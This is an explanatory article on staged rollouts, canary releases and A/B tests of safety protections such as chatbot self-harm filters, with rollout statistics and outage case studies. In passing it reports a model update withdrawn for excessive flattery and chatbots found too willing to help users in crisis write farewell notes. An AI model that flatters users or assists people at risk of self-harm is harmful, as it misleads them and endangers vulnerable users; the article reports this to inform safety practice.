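# Staged rollouts and A/B tests of safety policies, and the ethics of protecting some users less

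## What are staged rollouts and A/B tests, and what changes when the thing released is a protection?

Software companies seldom release a change to all their users at once. In a staged rollout, they release it to a small share of users first and widen the release if nothing breaks. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare the results. Engineers developed both methods for ordinary changes, such as a redesigned page or a faster server program. Social media platforms and AI companies now also use them for changes that protect people, such as a rule about which posts to remove, a filter against harmful content, or a safeguard on an AI model. Some users then go without the new protection for a time because the company decided to withhold it from them. The practice drew political attention in August 2026, when *Senators press TikTok over withholding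 of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) described a control group of about 10 percent of TikTok's users who did not get changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users a week and a filter for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The AI company Anthropic has a real filter of this kind on its chatbot Claude. It uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they unfold. When the classifier detects a possible crisis, a banner appears with helplines and a way to reach a trained professional. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some content had not been blocked because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said that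 it was tuning the thresholds.

A threshold is the score above which the filter acts. Lowering it is a tightening change, meant to give users more protection. Raising it is a loosening change, meant to reduce false positives, in which the filter interrupts something harmless.

Suppose the company has built a new version of the filter that also reacts when a user in visible distress asks for help with a farewell note. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI safety gaps* that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis and found most models too willing to help with such notes.

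The company can begin in shadow mode, where the new filter runs on live conversations and records what it would have done while the old filter still makes the decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to software that learns by trial and error, recommends this step before any user encounters the new version of a safety-critical system. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of engineering guidance, describes a similar method called traffic teeing, in which a test system receives a copy of the live traffic and discards its own replies. Because the new filter's actions never reach users, shadow mode can't show how they would respond, such as how a helpline banner might change what a chatbot user writes next.

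A canary release is the first step that affects users. The company turns on the new filter for 1 percent of them and widens the release only if no problems appear. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds first. If problems do appear, the company does a rollback, returning those users to the previous version.

A staged rollout is any release that reaches people in steps, and the people at each step need not be chosen at random. *Canary Release* (2014), a short reference article for programmers, lists random samples, employees, demographic groups and regions among the possible first recipients. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft Office releases a change in "rings", first to a few hundred employees at most, then to volunteers outside the company, and finally to everybody. Employees and volunteers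 are not typical users, which matters a good deal for a self-harm filter.

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new filter to measure the difference the change makes. Those who stay on the old filter are the control group. A holdout is a control group that remains on the old version after everyone else has the new one. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper on testing at LinkedIn, describes a typical holdout as 5 percent of users for more than a month.

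A guardrail metric is a measurement that blocks a release if it worsens, regardless of the main measurement. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes Spotify's rule, which is to ship a change only if at least one success metric improves and the test gives evidence that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a set margin. For the self-harm filter, the success metric might be the share of crisis conversations that end with an offer of help, and a guardrail might be the share of harmless conversations that the filter interrupts. Xia and colleagues list page views as an example of a guardrail, along with crash rates and loading times. A filter that stops some conversations could fail a guardrail like page views even when it works as intended, so guardrails need to be chosen carefully.

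### Limiting damage and measuring an effect

A canary release and an A/B test look alike to an engineer because in both, some users get the new version while the rest keep the old. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test. *Canary Release* advises against merging the two, which is the better approach here because how many people the company exposes, and for how long, depends on its aim.

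A canary is meant to limit the damage from a faulty change. In Google's example, a defective release makes 20 percent of the requests it handles fail. If the company sends the release to everyone, 20 percent of all requests fail, but if only 5 percent of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 1 percent. The company wants to use a small group and quickly detect obvious faults, such as crashes or error messages. *Canary Release* recommends a duration of minutes or hours. The standard argument for canaries is that updates released to everyone at once have been followed by worldwide outages.

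An A/B test measures the effect of a working change, which may be subtle, so it needs many people and at least several days. Xu and colleagues explain why an even split gives the most precise measurement. When a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference (the statistical noise around it) is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). That expression equals 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent, so a 1 percent canary gives a measurement with about 25 times the variance. They advise teams to move to an even split as soon as the risk looks small, and never to wait at a small share for a statistically significant result.

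Keeping a test small can even do more damage than expanding it. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1 percent. A test on 10 percent of users cannot detect the loss even after two weeks, but a test on 50 percent detects it in two days. The smaller test also loses more revenue, because 10 percent of users for fourteen days is more exposure than 50 percent for two.

A staged rollout without random assignment also makes effects harder to measure. The company can compare this week with last week, but weekends, holidays and news events also change how people behave. According to Xia and colleagues, this kind of monitoring reliably detects only changes of roughly 10 percent or more, while a randomized comparison can often detect changes under 1 percent. Comments from early users can mislead too. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers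 who commented liked it. The randomized comparison showed that engagement rose only among people who had created or edited a document, about 30 percent of the group, and fell among those who just read, and Microsoft then redesigned the feature.

### The asymmetry between tightening and loosening

All of this engineering advice locates the danger in the new version. Xu and colleagues make the assumption explicit in a formula. They define the risk of giving a change to a share q of users as

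R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative size of the effect on the people whom the change touches, g(r) grows with the fraction of traffic it touches, and h(q) grows with the share of users who receive it. Both functions have a floor, so that a very bad change counts as risky even when it affects few people, which is sensible for anything to do with suicide. Because risk grows with q, the smallest share looks safest. But the formula has no term for people who are worse off without the change. Xu and colleagues do count slowness as a drawback, but mainly because it loses time, money and innovation.

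The formula gets the direction of the risk right when a change loosens a protection. If the company raises the filter's threshold for 1 percent of users, those users face more risk. But when a change tightens a protection, the users outside the canary are the ones more exposed, so a 1 percent canary leaves 99 percent of users with the old, weaker protection.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with 10 million weekly users would have 15,000 such users. In a hypothetical case where each has one such conversation a week, and the weaker filter misses 20 percent of them and the stronger one 10 percent, the weaker filter would miss 3,000 conversations a week and the stronger one 1,500.

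If the company loosens the filter for 1 percent of users for a week, it misses 15 more conversations than if it had left the filter alone. Tightening the filter for the same share of users over a week means missing 1,485 more than if it had tightened the filter for everyone. In general, if N conversations are at stake, the two miss rates differ by d, and a fraction q of users get the change, a partial release misses N × q × d more conversations when the change loosens the filter and N × (1 − q) × d more when it tightens it.

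The 99 percent are no worse off than they were the day before. That is relevant to whether the company has wronged them, but it does not change the number of missed conversations.

The number of missed conversations depends as much on how long a test runs as on the share of users without the new filter. A four-hour canary of the tightening change results in about 35 missed conversations, and one left running for a week results in 1,485. A half-and-half A/B test leads to 750 a week. A 5 percent holdout leads to 75 a week, or 300 over four weeks, which is far fewer than the week-long canary, but they all fall on the same small group. Precision depends on the split through the expression 1/(q(1 − q)), which has the same value whether 5 percent or 95 percent of users have the new filter. So a company that measures a tightening change with a lopsided split loses no precision by putting the larger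 group on the stronger filter.

The table shows who has the weaker version under each design, assuming the new filter works as intended.

| Design | Who has weaker protection if the change tightens | Who has it if the change loosens | For how long | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | Nobody | Everyone | Until a rollback, if the change loosens | Only how the figures before and after differ |
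| Shadow mode | Everyone | Nobody | While the recording runs | Where the two filters disagree, but not how people respond |
| Canary release to 1% | 99% | 1% | Ideally minutes or hours | Whether something is plainly broken |
| Staged rollout | Those still waiting | Those already reached | Often weeks | Faults that appear at larger scale; the effect itself only with random assignment |
| A/B test, half and half | Half | Half | A week or more | The size of the effect |
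| Holdout of 5% | 5% | 95% | Often more than a month | Whether the effect lasts |

Shadow mode is the gentlest way to test a looser filter, because nobody loses any protection. When a company uses it to test a stricter filter, everyone keeps the old one, and the company accumulates records of people whom the new filter flagged but who got no additional help.

A rollback likewise restores a protection if the change loosened the policy, and removes one if the change tightened it. Automatic rollback is harmless enough for a new button, but after a tightening change it can withdraw a safeguard from people who already had it.

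### Changes that do both, and changes nobody intended

Few real changes are purely one or the other. The filter for farewell notes will also trigger when a novelist writes one for a character. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as direct expressions of it. A banner inconveniences a novelist less than a refusal to continue does.

Because crises are rare, even a low error rate means wrongly interrupting many people. Suppose the old filter wrongly interrupts 0.5 percent of the users who are in no danger, and the new one 1 percent. Each week, the new filter would reach 1,500 more people in crisis but also interrupt about 50,000 more who are not. OpenAI compares this to medical testing. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

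The companies therefore report both kinds of error in their own tests. In Anthropic's test of single messages about self-harm, run without the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of the clearly risky messages, compared with 97.2 percent for the earlier Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests, while Opus 4.1 refused none. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI measured a 39 percent improvement in safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. In ordinary chats, it found no meaningful preference among users for replies with or without the notes. In Spotify's terms, the first measure is a success metric and the second is a guardrail metric. If a company only moves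 a classifier's threshold, it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

Other changes alter a protection unintentionally. An AI company might update its model to make it faster or better at writing, and also change how the model behaves in a crisis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that an update alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so it can affect tasks very different from the one it was meant to improve. The paper cites earlier work in which further training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

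OpenAI's published scores have moved in this way, whatever the causes. On a standard set of self-harm prompts, where higher is safer, OpenAI reported 0.836 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last change is too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI also found that another GPT-5.1 model's responses to self-harm prompts with images had become worse.

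Tests before release do not establish what such an update will do in use. OpenAI builds its offline tests from conversations close to the worst case, and relies on live measurement to see how common a risk is and how users' behavior shifts. The two sets of results can differ. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in live experiments with GPT-5.3 Instant, and said it would investigate the disparities between its offline and online results. When a company does not know whether an update tightens or loosens a protection, there is a strong case for a canary, since it at least limits how many people are exposed to an unexpected loosening.

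### Harm from delay and harm from a faulty safeguard

Any policy for releasing protections has to weigh the harm that a new safeguard would have prevented among people still waiting for it against the harm that the safeguard does if it is faulty. A faulty safeguard may block people who need an answer, or break and let through what the old version caught.

A rough calculation can weigh these harms. Let D be the harm that a working filter would prevent each day if everyone had it, F the additional harm each day if everyone had a faulty one, and p the probability of a fault that a canary would reveal. If engineers need about the same time to detect and reverse a fault with a canary as without, as Google assumes in its simple model, the canary reduces expected harm when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × D. The canary's size and length don't affect the result, because they multiply both sides equally.

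In the example, a working filter prevents 1,500 missed conversations a week. A filter that broke completely would miss all 15,000, 12,000 more than the old one. On those figures, a canary is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above one in nine. It may be reasonable to fear that with an untried classifier, but probably not with a small adjustment to a threshold that has already run in shadow mode. Once the canary has run long enough for a fault to show, extending it delays the new filter for the remaining users without making the release safer.

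The calculation counts only the conversations the filter misses. A fault that made the filter interrupt everyone who mentioned sadness would mostly harm people cut off in the middle of an ordinary or difficult conversation. To include them, the company has to decide how many interruptions are as bad as one missed crisis, which it can't learn from an A/B test.

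## What is the engineering case for going gradually?

A canary release is worth its delay only if live use reveals faults that earlier tests miss. It probably will, because devices, network conditions and user behaviour differ between a company's test environment and the live service. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, a paper on how Netflix checks new releases, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) argue that fully reproducing the live service may be impossible. Some faults will therefore reach users however carefully the company tests beforehand.

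### From employees to everyone

Xia and colleagues describe how Microsoft Office releases a change through a series of rings. Microsoft runs an A/B test in each ring. If the results meet that ring's conditions, everyone in it gets the new version and a new test begins in the next ring.

| Ring | Number of users | Length | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and employees who volunteer | Under a hundred to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no bug worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
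| Employees who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same limit on guardrail metrics, and no drop in use of the product |
| Volunteers outside the company | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Two to four weeks | The feature's own measurements improve, and nothing else worsens |
| All other users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Two to four weeks or longer | The feature's own measurements or the product's main success metrics improve |

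The conditions become stricter because smaller effects are detectable in larger groups. In the first ring, the smallest detectable change in a typical crash metric is about 10 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent in the last. Waiting longer in a small ring doesn't help much, since a second week brings in only about 20 percent more users.

Xia and colleagues examined several hundred of these releases from 2018. In the two employee rings, 35 percent of the releases caused a statistically significant movement in a guardrail metric. The movement appeared within three days in 79 percent of those cases and within seven days in the rest. They estimated that a second week would have revealed movements in only 3 percent more. But about 30 percent of releases in the two later rings also moved a guardrail metric, so the early rings don't catch everything.

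Not all of these movements reflected faults. Xia and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 1 percent of the time. At that threshold, a harmless release with twenty independent guardrail metrics would have about an 18 percent chance of showing a significant movement in at least one of them.

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide from the company's testing team, strongly advises against assuming that results from employees will apply exactly to the general population. It recommends starting again at 1 percent of ordinary users, then moving to 5 and 10 percent.

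At each step, software has to check the data before it compares the two groups. If Microsoft assigns half the users to each version but receives noticeably fewer records from one, something is wrong with the comparison. For example, a version that crashes before it can send a report might look healthier than it is.

A comparison can also miss a fault that affects both groups. Microsoft News once tested a small change to its page, and a mistake in the shared settings removed the search box for both the test group and the control group, so the two showed no difference. Microsoft found the problem only by comparing them with users outside the experiment, and then shut the test down. A company testing a new safety filter could miss a similar fault if the test setup accidentally weakened the old filter too.

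The final element is the rollback. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks, described its system in *Code Orange* (2025). Each engineering team decides in advance which measurements show that a release has failed and what to do about it. If a step fails, the rollback starts automatically. Cloudflare sends new software to its own employees first and then to growing percentages of customers, "starting with free users". Under this order, free users encounter faults before paying customers do, but they would also receive new protections earlier.

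### When to widen the release

Before LinkedIn adopted a common rule, its engineers chose their own steps for expanding an experiment to more users. Xu and colleagues counted more than 300 different sequences of steps in 2015. The average experiment went through four steps of about six days each, and engineers kept experiments at 5 percent of users for almost as long as at 50 percent.

Their replacement has four phases. LinkedIn first takes small steps, then spends at least a week at an even split. Engineers worried about server load may then add a stop at, say, 75 percent for a day or less. Xu and colleagues recommend the last phase, a long holdout, only when the team has a clear question to answer with it.

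In the first phase, LinkedIn widens a release to a share q of users if the risk R(q) is below a tolerance that each measurement's owner sets. Suppose a change worsens a measurement by 4 percent among the people it affects, and it affects half of all traffic. Leaving aside the floors in the formula, the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × q. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the release can grow to at most 25 percent of users.

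LinkedIn can only estimate a change's effect, so each day it tests whether the risk at the next step is above or below the tolerance. It accepts up to a 20 percent chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1 percent chance of holding back one that is safe. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, it recommends expanding the release anyway.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on data from 484 past experiments. After one day at 5 percent of users, it would have expanded 58 percent of them to more users, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions. Over the whole first phase, the rule would have stopped 29 percent of the experiments and brought the rest to an even split in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. This shows that the rule is fast and consistent, but not that the changes it stopped were harmful or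 that the ones it expanded were harmless.

LinkedIn tolerates the 20 percent error rate because it has other ways to spot bad experiments quickly. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a few days of lower revenue, but it would be hard to defend for a loosened self-harm filter, because restoring the old filter would not help the people whose conversations it would have caught in the meantime.

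### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

An engineer watching a canary wants to know about a fault immediately, and so tends to keep checking. This produces more false alarms with ordinary statistical tests, which assume that the engineer compares the groups only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Under that assumption, the usual 5 percent threshold means that two identical versions will appear different one time in twenty. If the engineer instead checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance that random variation will cross the threshold.

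Spotify's *Peeking problem* shows how repeated checks raise the false alarm rate. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks would be 1 − 0.95^k, or about 40 percent for ten checks. Successive checks share most of their data, so the actual increase is smaller, but five checks still raise the rate from 5 percent to about 14 percent. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on this problem in A/B testing, describes the extreme case, in which someone who waits as long as it takes for a significant result is certain to get one.

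Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checking, raised none. Engineers waste time on false alarms, searching for faults that don't exist, and eventually people stop trusting the canary. If the change is a protection, each false alarm also delays it.

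A sequential test works by using a margin of error wide enough to cover every possible check at once. Netflix compares the whole distribution of a measurement, meaning the share of observations that fall below each possible value. With n observations and an accepted error rate of α, an ordinary test puts the measured distribution within this distance of the true one:

ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

This holds for a single check. The margin that Netflix uses holds at every sample size simultaneously:

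ε = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n )

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. With 1,000 observations and an error rate of 5 percent, the first margin is 4.3 percentage points and the second is 8.7. The sequential test therefore needs about four times as much data for the same precision. In return, the engineer can check the results at any time and stop as soon as the margins around the two versions no longer overlap.

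For serious faults, this is a good trade. One Netflix release made videos slower to start, and the sequential test detected the slowdown after about 65 seconds. Another had a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that the company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Comparing whole distributions also reveals faults that don't show up in the average. A release could leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which mostly affects people whose connections are already slow. For the same reason, a safety filter's average performance may be a poor guide to how it affects the people at greatest risk.

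The test also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong. In Lindon and colleagues' method, the engineer chooses the smallest difference that matters, and the test ends once the margin of error rules out anything larger. This is a firmer basis for widening a release than LinkedIn's default, which is to widen it after seven inconclusive days.

Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* presents another version for counts, such as numbers of errors, whose rates vary over time. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains why the company uses group sequential tests, which divide the accepted error rate among the checks. Spotify says the choice depends mainly on whether data arrive in batches or continuously and whether engineers can estimate how large the test will become.

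### Protective updates that went everywhere at once

Companies often change a protection without releasing new software, by editing its configuration (the settings and data that a running program reads, such as a filter's threshold or a list of known attack patterns). These edits can reach every server within seconds, which is useful against attackers but has also led to some very large outages.

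On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers new data for detecting attacks. The data caused CrowdStrike's program to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then introduced staged releases for this kind of data and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

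Google Cloud had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. A policy update with blank fields spread to its regions worldwide within seconds. The program that checks whether customers' requests are authorized and within quota crashed repeatedly when it read the blank fields. One of the larger regions took nearly three hours to recover. Google's remedies included spreading such data in stages, with time to detect problems at each stage.

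Cloudflare had two outages within three weeks later that year. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first to a file used by the company's bot-detection system. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network because the operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly. That day, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the program that reads it, and the program failed.

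Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the system produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on whether the query ran on an updated part of the database, and sent it to the whole network. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so the engineers at first suspected an attack. Staging the database change did not contain the failure because Cloudflare did not stage the release of the resulting file.

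Errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most of the traffic through Cloudflare's core network stopped. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06. Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

The second outage, on December 5, began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall inspects the first part of each request for malicious content. The company raised the amount the firewall could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released this change gradually. During the release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, using a system that applies changes everywhere within seconds.

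Turning off the tool exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The bug affected customers who account for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and nearly all requests to their sites returned errors. Automated alerts went off within three minutes, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare staged the urgent protection, but a minor, non-urgent change that accompanied it caused the outage. If Cloudflare had first turned off the tool on 1 percent of its servers, and the alerts had worked as quickly, the outage would have affected roughly 0.28 percent of traffic for those three minutes.

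The engineers had applied a kill switch, which quickly disables a faulty rule, to a type of rule they had never used it on. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), written from outside the company, defends kill switches but points out that every such feature adds complexity, which can cause new failures. A company that relies on quick rollbacks needs to test them too.

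These outages show that fast global changes can fail badly, but we can't tell from them how often that happens. Cloudflare sends out one of its files every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and companies don't write post-mortems about updates that stopped an attack without incident.

### Whether the remedies have held

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better rollback systems, and then made the repairs its top engineering priority. Its plan required configuration changes to roll out in the same stages as new software, with the same automatic rollbacks. Cloudflare said that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

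The plan also changed what happens when a protective system breaks. Previously, the network returned an error if the bot detector failed. Cloudflare now wants it to let traffic through without a proper score, which engineers call failing open. This keeps websites available but lets some bots in, and Cloudflare expected to let customers choose between the two for some services. An AI company must similarly decide whether a broken self-harm filter should let conversations continue unchecked or stop them.

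Cloudflare aimed to finish by the end of March 2026. On May 1, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had completed the work, which it says would have prevented both outages. On January 22, while the work was under way, an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to leak routing information, according to Cloudflare's list of post-mortems.

It is too early to tell whether the remedies work. If an outage as severe as November's happens about once every six years, there would be roughly a 90 percent chance of going seven months without one even if the remedies had done nothing. A better test would be to count the faulty configuration changes that the new stages stop before they spread.

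Meta has published some evidence of that kind. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, by a Meta engineer, describes a system called AutoCanary. When someone proposes a configuration change, AutoCanary looks up which of Meta's services read that setting. For each enrolled service, it applies the change to some of the machines and checks their health. If any of these checks fails, it blocks the change.

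Adding canaries also blocks more safe changes, because each canary sometimes fails by chance and a change has to pass them all. In the engineer's hypothetical example, a safe change has an 86 percent chance of passing three canaries but only a 23 percent chance of passing six. Most of the drop comes from one unreliable canary, which a safe change passes only about 30 percent of the time. Without it, the chance of passing the other five is 76 percent.

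To find unreliable canaries, Meta regularly runs each one on a change to a setting that no service reads. Such a change can't break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. Skipping the worst canaries cut the average failure rate of individual runs by more than two-thirds. Meta has since seen one large incident that a skipped canary might have caught.

After Meta doubled the number of services that AutoCanary covered, configuration changes caused a smaller proportion of its large incidents. Meta introduced other precautions around the same time, so AutoCanary may not explain the whole decline. The company still uses the approach. *Trust but canary configuration safety at scale* (2026), Meta's introduction to a podcast with two of its engineers, says that faster development with AI increases the need for safeguards, and that machine learning is reducing irrelevant alerts and helping engineers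 find the cause of a fault faster.

### Faults that take longer to appear

Almost all of this evidence concerns failures that monitoring could detect within seconds or minutes, such as computers crashing, websites returning errors or videos not starting. A canary monitored only for error messages would have missed part of Cloudflare's November outage. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the bad file caused no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

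Harm from a weaker safeguard can be even harder to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, a problem that does not raise an error rate. Other harms may take weeks to develop, or affect too few people to show up in a small canary release. Xia and colleagues' estimate that a second week would reveal little more is based on guardrail metrics such as crashes and loading times, so it isn't evidence that slower harms are rare.

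Delaying a protection to watch for slow harms leaves users less protected in the meantime. Microsoft's first three rings can take four weeks or more, and holding back the improved self-harm filter for four weeks would mean about 6,000 more missed conversations. To justify that, the company would need reason to think the filter might do serious harm that takes that long to appear, and a way to measure it.

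## Can a small rollout detect rare harm?

A small rollout can reveal a rare harm only if the harm happens to someone in it. Canaries can catch crashes and stalled videos within seconds when these affect a large share of requests. But a serious injury connected with a chatbot or a social media feed might happen to only a few people in a million each week, so most small releases would end without one even if the change was dangerous.

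### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a harm happens to each user independently with probability p. The chance that all n users in a rollout escape it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if a company sees no incidents among n users, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works for groups of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were claiming that nobody had died in their keyhole operations.

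After 10,000 users without an incident, a company still can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. If those users had the change for a week, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents a week across the chatbot's 10 million weekly users. In general, if a canary on a share q of users has no incidents, there could still be up to about 3/q incidents over the same length of time once everyone has the change. For a 1 percent canary, that is 300, whatever the size of the service.

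The upper limit given by the rule of three can be too high to be very useful. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, imagine a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule excludes only rates above 1 in 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 patient-years, the drug could make it almost a hundred times as common and the rule would not exclude that increase.

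The rule also assumes that the company notices every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If a company learns of only one incident in ten, then no reported incidents among 10,000 users is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Even one in ten may be too high an estimate for a chatbot, since the company can see the conversation but usually not what the user does afterwards.

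However, 3/n is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and it should not be used as an estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using whatever else is known. After a clean trial of a new self-harm filter, a company that assumed 3,000 incidents a week might hold back a good filter because of a fault that probably doesn't exist.

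How far should a clean result change anyone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this for tests of AI models, and the arithmetic carries over to users. Suppose the harm rate is either 10 or 5 per million, and both seem equally likely beforehand. With n clean results, the odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.000005))^n

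For 100,000 users this is about 0.61, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to 38 percent. A single incident among the 100,000 would instead raise it from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. Neither result would justify much of a change in policy.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, rather than harms that somebody has thought to look for. Testers run the system on one input after another, updating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a new kind of failure, and stop when the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The inputs must be drawn independently from the same population, a requirement that inputs from employees and volunteers don't meet.

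Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to draw out a bad answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. In 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse, they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. Developers can use this method to anticipate rare bad answers before release, but it doesn't measure how many people those answers would hurt.

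### The human cost of proof

The rule of three is useful when a harm hasn't occurred. Most harms that safeguards address already occur under the old version, so the company has to compare the rates of harm under the old and new versions, which requires waiting for harms to happen.

Vaccine researchers have the same problem. Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives a standard formula for the observation time y that each of two equal groups needs:

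y = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λc + λv) / (λc − λv)²

Here λc is the rate of disease in the control group and λv the rate in the vaccinated group. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. So (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.84.

Now let λ be the rate of some harm per user-week (one person using the service for one week) under the old version, and suppose a new protection cuts it by a fraction r. The protected rate is (1 − r)λ, and the formula becomes

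y = 7.84 × (2 − r) / (r²λ)

Each user-week in the control group brings rλ more expected harm than a user-week in the protected group. The expected number of extra harms in the control group is therefore

y × rλ = 7.84 × (2 − r) / r

The base rate λ has cancelled out. If a harm is ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many people, each facing a tenth of the risk, so the same number suffer a harm that the protection would have prevented.

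The table assumes 10 harms per million user-weeks under the old version.

| Reduction in harm | User-weeks per group | Harms in the control group | Of these, extra harms | Extra harms if the protected group is very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 million | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.7 million | 47 | 24 | 16 |
| 20% | 35 million | 353 | 71 | 39 |

A company that wants conventional proof that a protection halves the rate of a serious injury should expect about 24 people to suffer that injury during the test. Proving that a weaker protection works would take more injuries.

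The last column assumes a protected group much larger than the unprotected one. With k protected users for every unprotected one, the number of extra harms is 7.84 × (1 + (1 − r)/k) / r, which falls towards 7.84/r as k grows. A large protected group adds very little statistical noise to the comparison, so the control group can be smaller. Most of the decrease in extra harms happens while k is still fairly small. With nine protected users for each unprotected one, the proportions reported at TikTok, demonstrating a 50 percent reduction takes about 17 extra harms.

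These figures rest on a normal approximation, which treats the number of harms in each group as if it followed a bell curve. That is reasonable for dozens of harms but doubtful for one or two, as in the protected group when r is 0.9. *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events* (2026) provides a rough check with a different approximation, in which the total number of events needed is 4 × 7.84 / (ln(1 − r))². For a 50 percent reduction, this gives 65 events, close to the 71 implied here. For a 90 percent reduction, it gives only 6, compared with 12 here, and 6 is too few. If only five harms occurred, all in the control group, an exact test would still not reach the 5 percent level.

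A test's power depends on how many harms occur, and adding people who are not harmed increases it very little. Bosomprah calls a trial of 6,000 children small if only about 20 cases are likely in its control group. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated rare events and found that the power of two common tests stayed at 50 to 60 percent as the sample grew while the number of events remained fixed.

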